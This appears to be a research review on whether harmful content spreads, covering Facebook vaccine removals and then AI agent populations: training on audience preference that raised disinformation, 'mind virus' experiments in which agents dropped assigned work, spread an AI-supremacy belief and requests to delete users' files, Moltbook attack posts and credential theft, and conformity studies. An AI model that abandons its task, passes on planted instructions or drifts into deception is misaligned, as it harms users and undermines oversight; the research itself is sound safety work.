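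These results don't show that the policy backfired, or that it failed on pages. Engagement on anti-vaccine pages could plausibly have been anywhere from 72% below the forecast to 90% above it, so a large reduction is possible. In groups, the increase was no longer significant when the researchers compared it with the change in pro-vaccine groups. An earlier version with a larger sample, Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues' *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022), found an average drop of 37% in engagement on anti-vaccine pages, but engagement returned to the forecast range several times during 2021. The safest reading is that posts fell sharply without a matching sustained decrease in engagement.

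### Why the audience may have stayed

Broniatowski and colleagues think Facebook's design gave people other routes to anti-vaccine material after the company removed some of it. Anti-vaccine pages linked to one another, so someone who lost one page could find the next. The odds that a post contained such a link fell to 30% of the forecast, but the network of pages stayed connected. Pages and groups also posted the same links within seconds of each other, so deleting one copy left others in place. The removals did split the network of pages and groups that posted links this way, but new groups later reconnected it. The remaining material could still reach people's feeds because Facebook's ranking promotes posts that attract reactions.

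The researchers simulated the pages and groups, and the simulation matched the real data best when they assumed that removals moved demand to the remaining venues without reducing it. Links to less moderated platforms such as BitChute, Rumble and Gab also became about three times as common.

The arrival of vaccines could also explain the result. The first COVID-19 vaccines became available within weeks of the first removals, giving people who distrusted them a new reason to look for stories about side effects. If this alone would have raised engagement in anti-vaccine groups to double the forecast, then the observed level, 33% above the forecast, would mean the removals cut engagement by a third. The pro-vaccine series is meant to rule this out, but it includes only eight groups, and supporters and opponents may not respond to the same news in the same way. Facebook also removed some of the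 pro-vaccine pages, so the policy may have affected the comparison series.

Engagement is also an imperfect measure of exposure. A post with many angry comments may have had fewer readers than one that people read without reacting. The study had no view counts or data from private groups.

### A fault in the remedy

Suppose the explanation based on demand is right, and a group's 1,000 members each read ten anti-vaccine posts a week. If moderators cut the supply from 100 posts to 32, each member can still read ten, and total exposure stays at 10,000 views a week. The deleted posts may all have deserved their harm scores, but deleting them doesn't reduce total exposure, because members read the remaining posts instead.

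The study is therefore more useful for judging a remedy than for deciding how to score posts. A platform that reported only the number of posts would have claimed a reduction of half or more. Tracking engagement would have revealed a problem, but not how to fix it.

Removal can work when it covers every route by which a source's posts reach a reader. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut exposure by applying a filter to volunteers' feeds that covered everything the chosen sources posted, however it got there. Facebook's vaccine policy, by contrast, left many similar pages and groups open.

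In George Washington University's *Facebook's design makes it unable to control misinformation* (2023), Broniatowski calls for attention to "design and architecture" as well as to content and algorithms. This is close to the case for measuring the rules of interaction. But his team observed only one design, before and after a policy change, so their explanation of why the removals fell short is still an untested hypothesis. One way to test it would be to limit how many groups can receive the same link at once.

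Allen favours a lighter remedy, in which users add context to misleading posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that such notes on X reduced reposts, by an estimated 137 per post for text-only posts. The effect varied with how quickly the note appeared, and reposts often rose slightly for posts that had few to begin with. Users can also add notes to accurate but misleading stories, so notes suit the doctor headline better than deletion does. But the fall in reposts doesn't show whether readers moved on to similar posts without notes.

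## Do groups of AI agents favour harmful content?

Evidence on AI agents is thinner than evidence on people, and it is mixed. When researchers trained language models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred, most kinds of harmful content became slightly more common, so the covariance between harm and selection was probably positive. When agents tried to persuade one another of an idea, harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, so the covariance was negative. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, posts containing attacks had much higher average scores than other posts, but two posts could account for the whole difference, so the sign of the covariance is unknown.

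### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to appeal to simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, read both and chose one. El and Zou kept only the message that most of them preferred and trained the model to write more messages like it. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

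They then gave the models new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag the harmful ones. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the second version.

| Task and type of harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% to 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% to 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8%) |
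| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+40%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−29%) |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The absolute changes are small. The 189% increase in disinformation amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. One of the false posts put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. Qwen's 40% increase in misleading sales pitches amounts to about four more misleading pitches among 1,024 products.

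Llama's news posts, by contrast, became both more popular with the audience and more accurate. Perhaps the audience was rewarding something other than falsehood, such as a vivid style, that led Qwen but not Llama to invent details. Soubki and colleagues saw a similar side effect in their arithmetic experiments.

Selection probably didn't produce the whole increase in Qwen's false posts. With two candidates for each article, an audience that chose the false post every time could at most have doubled the share of false posts, from 1.66% to 3.3%. The trained model reached 3.97% when it learned only from the winning posts, and 4.79% when it also learned from the audience's comments. Chance may explain some of the excess, since each rate rests on a few dozen false posts at most, but training may also have made the model more likely to get facts wrong.

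Qwen's sales pitches give another reason to suspect this. After training on winning pitches alone, the model misrepresented products in 1.43% of pitches, up from 0.91%, yet the audience preferred its new pitches to its old ones only 50.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Training a copy of the model on randomly chosen messages would show how much of each increase came from the audience's choices.

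A separate experiment shows how much such a comparison can matter. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, and its score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. When they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from Reddit, where people write the posts, its score fell to 21.4%. With lighter training, the Reddit version did slightly worse than the Moltbook one. The drop after training on Moltbook posts is therefore not enough to show that text written by AI agents is more damaging to models than text written by people.

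El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This shows that an improvement with simulated customers can carry over to human ones. The comparisons can't establish whether people preferred the misleading pitches, because the trained model's pitches were mostly honest and differed from the old ones in other ways too.

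These were per-output tests, because GPT-4o judged one message at a time. They detected the changes because selection had altered the model itself. A developer who had tested only the original Qwen would have expected about 17 false posts per thousand, but the model trained on audience feedback produced 48.

### Passing an idea from agent to agent

In El and Zou's experiments, a simulated audience did the selecting, whereas in *Mind Viruses* the agents that received an idea determined whether it spread further. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL, call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads agents that adopt it to pass it on.

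In the first setting, six agents running the same model shared a software project. The researchers gave one agent a belief to spread and allowed it only to send messages. Two of the beliefs were largely benign (that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, and that whales need protection), and the other two were harmful (that one particular country should dominate the world, and that AI should dominate people).

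At the end of each run, the agents learned that they were about to lose their working memory, and each had one last chance to write in its memory file. A language model scored the file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it supported the belief. An agent counted as converted only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly argued for the belief, so merely discussing whales with another agent was not enough.

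Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 took up the belief in AI supremacy, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Benign beliefs spread in nearly all the models. Both kinds spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

When Gemini agents did adopt the belief in AI supremacy, they dropped their assigned work and often left files meant to preserve the belief. The most serious step, sending commands to the network, occurred in 1 of 20 trials. Benign beliefs also disrupted work. Some Claude Haiku 4.5 agents abandoned their programming tasks to design software for translating whale sounds. Their messages would score close to zero for harm, but the software they had been assigned to write would not have been delivered.

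The second setting tested whether an idea could spread further. Two agents exchanged messages for a few turns and then kept only their files. Agents that had adopted the idea then met new agents, for up to ten steps. A language model read the files to judge whether an agent had adopted the idea and was likely to spread it. The researchers separately asked the agents questions to check whether they still held the original belief.

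Groups of agents often did not favour harmful content. In the terms of the Price equation, selection favoured benign beliefs, and transmission made the others less harmful. For example, one message about American dominance turned, over several steps, into a note about the operating system the agents were running on, and agents kept passing it on just as readily. Some harmful beliefs survived all ten steps largely intact, but none of these spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

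The researchers also tested four ideas that asked agents to do something specific, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Agents that had stored the request in the file of standing instructions they read whenever they start passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that had stored it elsewhere did so in only 17%, mostly because they failed to mention it to the next agent. For the request to keep spreading, each agent must pass it on to more than one other on average, which would require meeting two agents at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

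A model's resistance depended on more than how new or capable it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly all of them unless its standing instructions were blank. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected the belief in AI supremacy, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. All of these models are older than the strongest ones now in use.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune to them. The warning still worked when the researchers adapted the ideas to get past it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded the agents that had approached them to delete the idea from their files. Giving agents work to do also slowed the spread, mainly because they focused on the work and did not pass the idea on.

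In the researchers' own copy of Moltbook, where agents communicated through posts, ideas that relied on persuasion alone failed to spread. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts diluted the idea. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that any had been very successful.

The covariance is therefore negative in these experiments, at least for beliefs. Its size elsewhere is harder to estimate. The researchers had refined the ideas to spread, mostly using Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the ideas were not a random sample of what agents might say to one another. Other models may also have resisted partly because nobody had tailored the ideas to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, since attempts to tailor even harmless requests to it failed.

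### How much of Moltbook is harmful?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Its members are agents that people have set up, usually with files describing a personality and some rules. They visit on a schedule and follow instructions downloaded from the site, which tell them to read the feed, comment and perhaps post.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) labelled about 2.5 million posts and comments from the first 40 days, using software that compared each one with examples checked by people. It classed 27.6% as unsafe (17.3% manipulative, 7.2% malicious and 3.1% toxic). *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, used similar categories but labelled posts with a language model. It classed 18.3% of 228,684 posts as harmful and only 1.5% as malicious.

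Part of the gap arises because most of the items in the larger study were comments. The definition of "manipulative" also matters, since it covers flattery and appeals to fear, and 10a Labs warns that its own definition may include ordinary talk among agents. By other measures the site is calm. Brach and colleagues found that anger was the leading emotion in only 63 of about 230,000 posts. Estimates of the per-output rate for Moltbook therefore vary widely, even without accounting for what spreads.

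A few accounts produced much of the harm. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten authors out of 30,528 wrote 141,258 unsafe items, or 20.5% of the total. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, found that political propaganda made up 1% of posts and that ten agents wrote 24% of it.

The ten Moltbook authors in the first study received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that votes fail to penalise unsafe behaviour, but it isn't evidence that agents reward it, because downvotes are rare across Moltbook. The ratio is about 163 to 1 for all posts and 785 to 1 for all comments, so the ten authors' ratio is not unusual.

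They also did not receive an unusual number of upvotes for their output. They received at most 0.57 upvotes per item, while posts averaged 2.40 and comments 0.13. Whether 0.57 is high or low depends on how many of their items were comments.

Harmful comments often appear below harmless posts. Only 20% of malicious comments were on malicious posts. If a harmless post becomes popular, agents that open it may also read the malicious comments below it. An evaluator who weighted posts by popularity and ignored the comments would miss that exposure.

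### Do harmful posts get more votes?

A researcher could find the sign of the covariance on Moltbook by correlating each post's harm score with its votes or, preferably, its exposures. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) made a simpler comparison in *Agents in the Wild*. They searched nine days of posts for patterns that suggested an attack, such as hidden instructions or attempts to talk other agents out of their safety rules. Posts that matched had an average vote score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for other posts.

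If that sixfold advantage were typical, it would be a strong reason to measure what spreads. Attacks made up about 4% of content, but with a sixfold advantage they would receive about 20% of the votes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform "actively amplifies adversarial content".

But a few posts can skew an average. The two highest-scoring posts on the site, both of which Zhang and colleagues list as attempts at manipulation, scored about 730,700 each, or 1.46 million together. If 4% of the 137,485 posts were attacks, there were about 5,500 of them, and their average advantage of 258 points adds up to 1.42 million. The two posts could therefore account for the entire difference, and a typical attack post may have scored no higher than any other post.

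There are also good reasons to doubt those scores. The dataset contains 27,269 agents, so a score of 730,700 amounts to about 27 votes per agent. One popular post described a flaw in the voting system and included code for sending 50 votes at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues' later, larger collection covers the same weeks, and no post in it has more than 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook may have removed the extra votes in the meantime.

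*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) links the accounts that wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts to what looks like a comment farm. These three accounts and a fourth wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on one day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This makes the scores a poor guide to what other agents liked, though it doesn't prove that the accounts' owner also bought or faked votes.

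Comments give a weaker signal than the average scores. Jose and colleagues found that propaganda posts received 7.8 comments on average, 11% more than the 7.0 on other posts. Of the replies to political propaganda, 69% were neither political nor propaganda. Another 6.6% were political propaganda, about three times the share under ordinary posts, so it may spread a little through replies.

Votes and comments can also rank posts differently. In Zhang and colleagues' data, posts about cryptocurrency, a subject that attracted many scams, scored 64% lower than other posts but received 35% more comments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern across the site, in which upvotes grow more slowly than discussion. An evaluator using comments as a proxy for exposure could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one using votes.

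*When Agents Talk* reports that posts about identity and philosophy attracted more engagement on average than technical ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 38% of items about identity as manipulative, compared with 9% of items about technology. These findings are at most indirect evidence that manipulative posts attract more engagement, because the popular identity posts could be the harmless ones and the two studies used different samples.

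### The people behind the agents

Even a reliable correlation would be hard to interpret, because people steered much of the activity. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, according to Li. The exposed database also let people post directly under any agent's name.

Li tried to use timing to separate autonomous activity from activity influenced by humans. An agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, because it wakes on a schedule, while an owner who steps in makes the intervals less regular. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough for Li to call them autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the rest fell in between.

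Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after a security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, which allowed a partial check on how much owners influenced the posts. In the first six hours after it reopened, 88% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall, as one would expect if their owners were directing them. Hostility towards humans, which had prompted alarming headlines, fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.06% afterwards. None of the six themes that Li traced to their first appearance began with a clearly autonomous agent.

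However, irregular timing doesn't prove that a person is typing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents posted irregularly, often several times a second and then not at all for a while, which looks more like a script running in bursts. A person presumably wrote the script, but Li's 54.8% may include both owners who directed every post and owners who started a program and left it running.

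Human involvement in the harmful posts undermines any claim that a population of agents, left alone, came to favour such content. It doesn't make the posts any safer for agents that read them. 10a Labs documented attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to install untrusted software, which could work whether a person or an agent wrote the posts. It also found two spam campaigns, one of which produced about 5,000 posts in a minute.

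The instructions that agents downloaded from the site may have influenced their behaviour most. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after six changes to these instructions. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell by 88%. When it told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main forum, such posts there fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. Much of this drop reflected a general fall in posting, since cryptocurrency's share of the forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. That share later rose above 50%, after other rules changed.

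Encouraging agents to vote had less effect than adding voting to their checklist. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the checklist for each visit did not include voting until March. After Moltbook added it, the share of comments with any upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. These comparisons have no control group, and several changes overlapped with other events. Even so, they support studying the rules of interaction, because the low number of votes may reflect a missing instruction rather than what agents prefer.

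### Unequal attention without a ranking program

Agents' attention on Moltbook is very uneven. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, more than half of posts have no upvotes, the Gini coefficient for posts is about 0.78, and the top 1% of agents have 43.5% of upvotes. Earlier estimates of this inequality are higher. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts had 96.6% of upvotes, and Li cites a Gini coefficient of 0.979. Both figures come from the site's first weeks, when the enormous scores may still have been in the data.

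Moltbook's feed can sort posts by score, which may explain some of this inequality. But attention can become concentrated even without a complex ranking algorithm. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simple simulated platform where language-model agents could post, repost and follow one another. A small group of accounts still gained much of the influence, and polarised accounts received disproportionate attention. They suggest the cause is a feedback loop in which reposts bring an account followers, who then see and repost more of what it writes.

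The six remedies tested, including showing posts in time order, produced modest improvements at best, and some made matters worse. This fits the finding that low-quality news links had a small advantage even on Mastodon, where no program ranks posts by engagement.

The covariance on the simulated platform was positive if polarised posts count as harmful. But many strongly held political views are harmless, so scoring posts for harm might produce a different result. The agents were also imitating human social media users, so their choices may be better evidence of what language models have learned about people's behaviour online than of what a team of coding agents would pass on to one another.

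## Can tests of a single model predict what a group will do?

Experiments with thousands of agents show that agents often behave differently in a group than they do alone, so testing one agent by itself may not show what the group will do. Agents that see one another's choices can settle on an option that few of them would have picked alone. But researchers have predicted what groups will do from tests of a single model, by measuring how its choices change as it sees more of what others have chosen.

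### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

In the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, people could sample 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. The researchers split the participants among separate "worlds". People in one world saw only the songs, while those in eight others also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict, because a song that took an early lead by chance could become a hit. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

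In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs because the models might have read about existing ones in training. Each agent saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and said which of the four it would recommend. To make the agents differ, they gave each one an invented age, gender, country and taste in music.

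For each model, 1,440 agents worked in an independent world, with the song titles in random order and no recommendation counts. Another 5,760 agents worked in eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 each. They took turns, and each saw how many recommendations every song had received so far in its own world. The last 5,760 worked in eight "strong influence" worlds, which also listed the most recommended songs first. The total was 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

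The independent world resembles an ordinary test of a single model, because it records what agents prefer when they can't see anyone else's choices. Hashemi and colleagues compared the other worlds with it using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in an influence world and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world, the divergence is

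the sum of *p*(*i*) × log(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)) over all songs.

It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. Suppose there are only two songs, and isolated agents split evenly between them. If an influence world splits 60–40, the divergence is 0.02, and if it splits 90–10, it is 0.37. (The researchers added half a recommendation to each song's count so that no share was zero.)

Their other measure, unpredictability, compares influence worlds with one another. For each song, it takes the absolute difference in share between every pair of worlds, then averages these over all pairs and songs. If two worlds both split 90–10 in favour of the same song, unpredictability is zero, although both have moved well away from the agents' isolated preferences. If they favour different songs, each song's share differs by 80 percentage points.

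### Early choices and lasting leads

Every model's recommendations moved away from its isolated preferences when it saw the counts. Average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios overstate the difference in behaviour, because divergence grows faster than the shift in shares. In the two-song example, a shift four times as large produces 18 times the divergence. People also listened to and downloaded songs, while agents read lyrics and made recommendations, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark.

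Parallel worlds with the same model often ended up with different favourites, especially among the eight models that did not reason step by step before answering. For these models, a song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two strong-influence worlds, compared with 0.3 points between two random halves of the independent world. With 48 songs, the average share was 2.1%. The five reasoning models were on average only slightly more unpredictable than people.

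Hashemi and colleagues also checked how well the first 30 agents' choices predicted those of all later agents. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of shares match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | Match with isolated preferences, weak influence | Match between first 30 and later choices, weak influence | Match with isolated preferences, strong influence | Match between first 30 and later choices, strong influence |
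|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

In the strong-influence worlds of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 690 agents almost exactly reproduced the preferences of the 30 before them. But a high correlation doesn't always mean copying, because the first 30 agents run the same model as the rest and some agreement would occur even if no agent saw any counts. A large gap between the two correlations is a clearer sign of copying. That gap was 0.60 for the non-reasoning models under strong influence and 0.19 for the reasoning models.

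People's choices moved back towards their isolated preferences over time. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, popularity matched those preferences better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The direction of change varied among the language models, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Populations that already follow their isolated preferences closely have less to correct, so a small change doesn't always mean they failed to correct. The worlds also stopped at 720 agents, and Hashemi and colleagues don't rule out a later correction.

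More capable models herded less. The correlation between divergence and a model's score on a general index of intelligence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence. The best models available now are more capable than all 13 tested, so they may well herd less on this task. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, persuasion between agents and rewards for conforming could increase herding.

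More capable models can also agree more. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied groups of agents choosing between two options in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. More capable models generally kept a consensus in larger groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so with 1,000 agents, the largest number tested, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. The two results may be compatible, because an agent with lyrics to read has a reason to disagree with the crowd, while one that sees only a stream of simple choices has little else to base its decision on.

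### Songs are not harms

The experiment by Hashemi and colleagues shows that choices made in isolation can be a poor guide to what a group promotes. It does not show that groups promote harmful things, because the choice of song harms no one and the researchers did not score the songs for harm.

An example shows why the result could still matter for harm. Suppose a feed has one harmful item and one harmless item, each with a single like. Each new agent likes one of them, with a probability equal to that item's share of the likes so far. Averaged over many runs, the harmful item gets 50% of the likes, just as it would if agents chose between the two with equal probability. But in any one run, its final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a one-in-ten chance that it ends above 90%. A developer who cares about the worst case needs to know the spread of outcomes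 as well as the average, and can't learn it from a single run.

Other work is more directly about harm. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two preprints following up on the majority-following experiment suggest the same mechanism can lead models to accept wrong answers and adopt unsafe values. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, address the possibility that social influence overrides the alignment of individual models. Hashemi and colleagues cite their work as evidence that populations can get stuck in states their members would not prefer.

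### Agreeing on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in a game with only two options. It builds on an experiment that three of the four researchers published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They found that groups of language-model agents could agree on a shared convention without central direction, and could favour one convention even when individual agents had no preference.

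In the game, the program picks two agents at random and each names one of two words. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, including what both players said. NERDS (2026), a Copenhagen research group involved in the work, explains that agents are never told they belong to a group. Their only incentive is to match their current partner, yet the whole population usually ends up using one word.

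Flint and colleagues tested 11 pairs of words with four models and found that interaction could change a model's initial preference in three ways:

- It could strengthen the preference. Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than the initial preference would suggest.
- It could create one. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
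- It could reverse one. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

An evaluator who tested Llama only in groups of up to five would have missed the reversal. Models that behave alike when tested alone can also diverge in groups. When the options were "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and the other two on "his".

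A group can develop a preference that no agent starts with, because agents react to their experiences. Suppose an agent with no history picks each of two words half the time, but after a failed match it picks word A 55% of the time. A test of its first choice would show no preference. In a group, about half of the first meetings fail, and each failure makes both agents more likely to pick A. As more agents say A, the others have more reason to say it too.

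Luck can outweigh this nudge in a small group, where a few early matches on word B may decide which word the group adopts. These chance effects largely cancel out in a large group. The share of GPT-4o populations that agreed on "African" rose from 60% with three agents to 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and virtually 100% with 1,000. Above some critical size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

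Larger groups were therefore more predictable in the word game, whereas the song worlds diverged even with 720 agents. The difference probably comes from how much history each system keeps. Song counts start at zero and never decrease, so the first few agents influence everyone who follows, however many there are. In the word game, agents forget everything but their last five meetings, and a chance streak among a few of them soon disappears in a large population.

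### Predicting the word from one model

Flint and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents without running a copy of a language model for each one. When agents choose between two words, each meeting has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings. They prompted each model with every one of these memories and recorded its probability of choosing each word. The simulated agents then chose words at random according to these probabilities. The results closely matched those from groups in which the model itself made every choice.

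For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the chance that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. Then

rate of change of *x*ₖ = −*x*ₖ + the sum of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) over all *i* and *j*.

The first term counts agents whose next meeting replaces memory *k*, and the sum counts agents that acquire it. This is a mean-field model, which tracks the share of agents in each state and ignores chance variation between individual meetings. That simplification works when the group is large enough for the variation to average out.

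The equation usually has two resting points, at which everyone remembers only one word or only the other. For some word pairs, one resting point is unstable, so a small disturbance drives the group away from it. For others, both are stable, and the group's starting state determines which one it reaches. The equation also correctly identified two word pairs on which large Llama populations never agree.

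Every number in this prediction comes from a single model answering prompts on its own. The group's behaviour followed from its members' reactions to all 1,365 histories, so an evaluator who tested only their first choice would have had just one row of the table.

The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of words grows, because with ten words instead of two there would be more than ten billion possible memories. Flint and colleagues also assumed that all agents run the same model and that any agent can meet any other. When they let agents add short explanations of their choices, preferences still emerged and grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also occur. A preferred word is not a harm, and they make no claim about which word a group should choose.

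### Position or popularity?

An evaluator who measures how agents respond to one another also has to decide which signals to vary. In Pierucci and colleagues' 48-item news feed, an item's position mattered far more than its likes, whether other agents or the researchers had added them. The fuller account of the experiment is an unpublished manuscript.

Hashemi and colleagues, by contrast, found that most models in the independent world chose about equally from every part of the list of 48 song titles. Of the models, only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred titles near the top, while people preferred them much more strongly. The counts also had a large effect under weak influence, where each agent saw the titles in a new random order, so position could not have favoured any song.

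The tasks may explain the difference. Hashemi and colleagues told agents to choose exactly four titles to look at more closely, which may encourage an agent to consider the whole list. Pierucci and colleagues had agents browse a feed modelled on Moltbook and endorse what they liked. The results suggest that agents' sensitivity to position or popularity varies between settings, so an evaluator can't measure it once and apply the result everywhere.

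The right safeguard depends on whether agents respond to likes or to position in the list. Hiding likes should reduce herding if agents respond to likes, but would do little if they respond to position. In that case, anyone who could manipulate the ranking could direct the whole population's attention without writing anything persuasive. Hashemi and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by listing the least popular songs first. Agents that favour the top of a list would then pick unpopular songs, while agents that follow the crowd would look further down.

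### Who has shared this post?

On a social network, agents differ in how many others they can see. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested whether measurements of one agent could predict how far a post would spread among 1,000 of them. Each agent saw a political post, was told that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported the post, and answered yes or no to sharing it. An agent that said no was asked again whenever more of those accounts shared the post.

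All the agents ran the same small model, mistral:7b. Baumann and Starnini asked it about each combination of *m* and *k* 200 times to estimate *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that it would agree to share. *f* depended on more than the fraction of contacts that had shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model agreed at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it agreed between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

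Because an agent can reconsider, its chance of having shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*))(1 − *f*(2, *k*)) … (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

If the chances at the first three decisions are 10%, 20% and 30%, the total chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Baumann and Starnini put these totals into a mean-field model for networks. The model accurately predicted how posts spread among the full set of language-model agents, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

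Simpler measurements failed. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over all the numbers of contacts in a network, they lost the differences between well-connected agents and the rest. In networks with a few very popular accounts, agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the population but had 94% of the weight in the average. The averaged response implied that almost any starting group could set off a network-wide cascade. With the full measurements, a cascade required a starting group of between 4% and 13% of agents, depending on the post.

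The error could also go the other way. In a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, a post supporting gun rights spread widely from a small start, as the full measurements predicted but the average did not. An evaluator can't fix this with a standard correction for the type of network, because the direction of the error depends on the post.

Measuring the response in one large group, as if every agent had 155 contacts, was usually worse still. This measurement predicted that posts would spread everywhere from the smallest start if agents responded to the fraction of contacts that had shared, and would hardly spread at all if they responded to the number.

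The successful prediction required measuring *f*(*m*, *k*) for each post and every number of contacts in the network, which took about two million queries per post. The agents were also unusually simple: they had no memory, and their prompts differed only in the post, *m* and *k*. A complete set of measurements was therefore bound to describe them well, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. A real agent may also respond to who shared a post, what they said about it and what happened the last time the agent shared something. Each of these adds another quantity to measure, and so does each additional model in the population.

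### Are models easier to influence than people?

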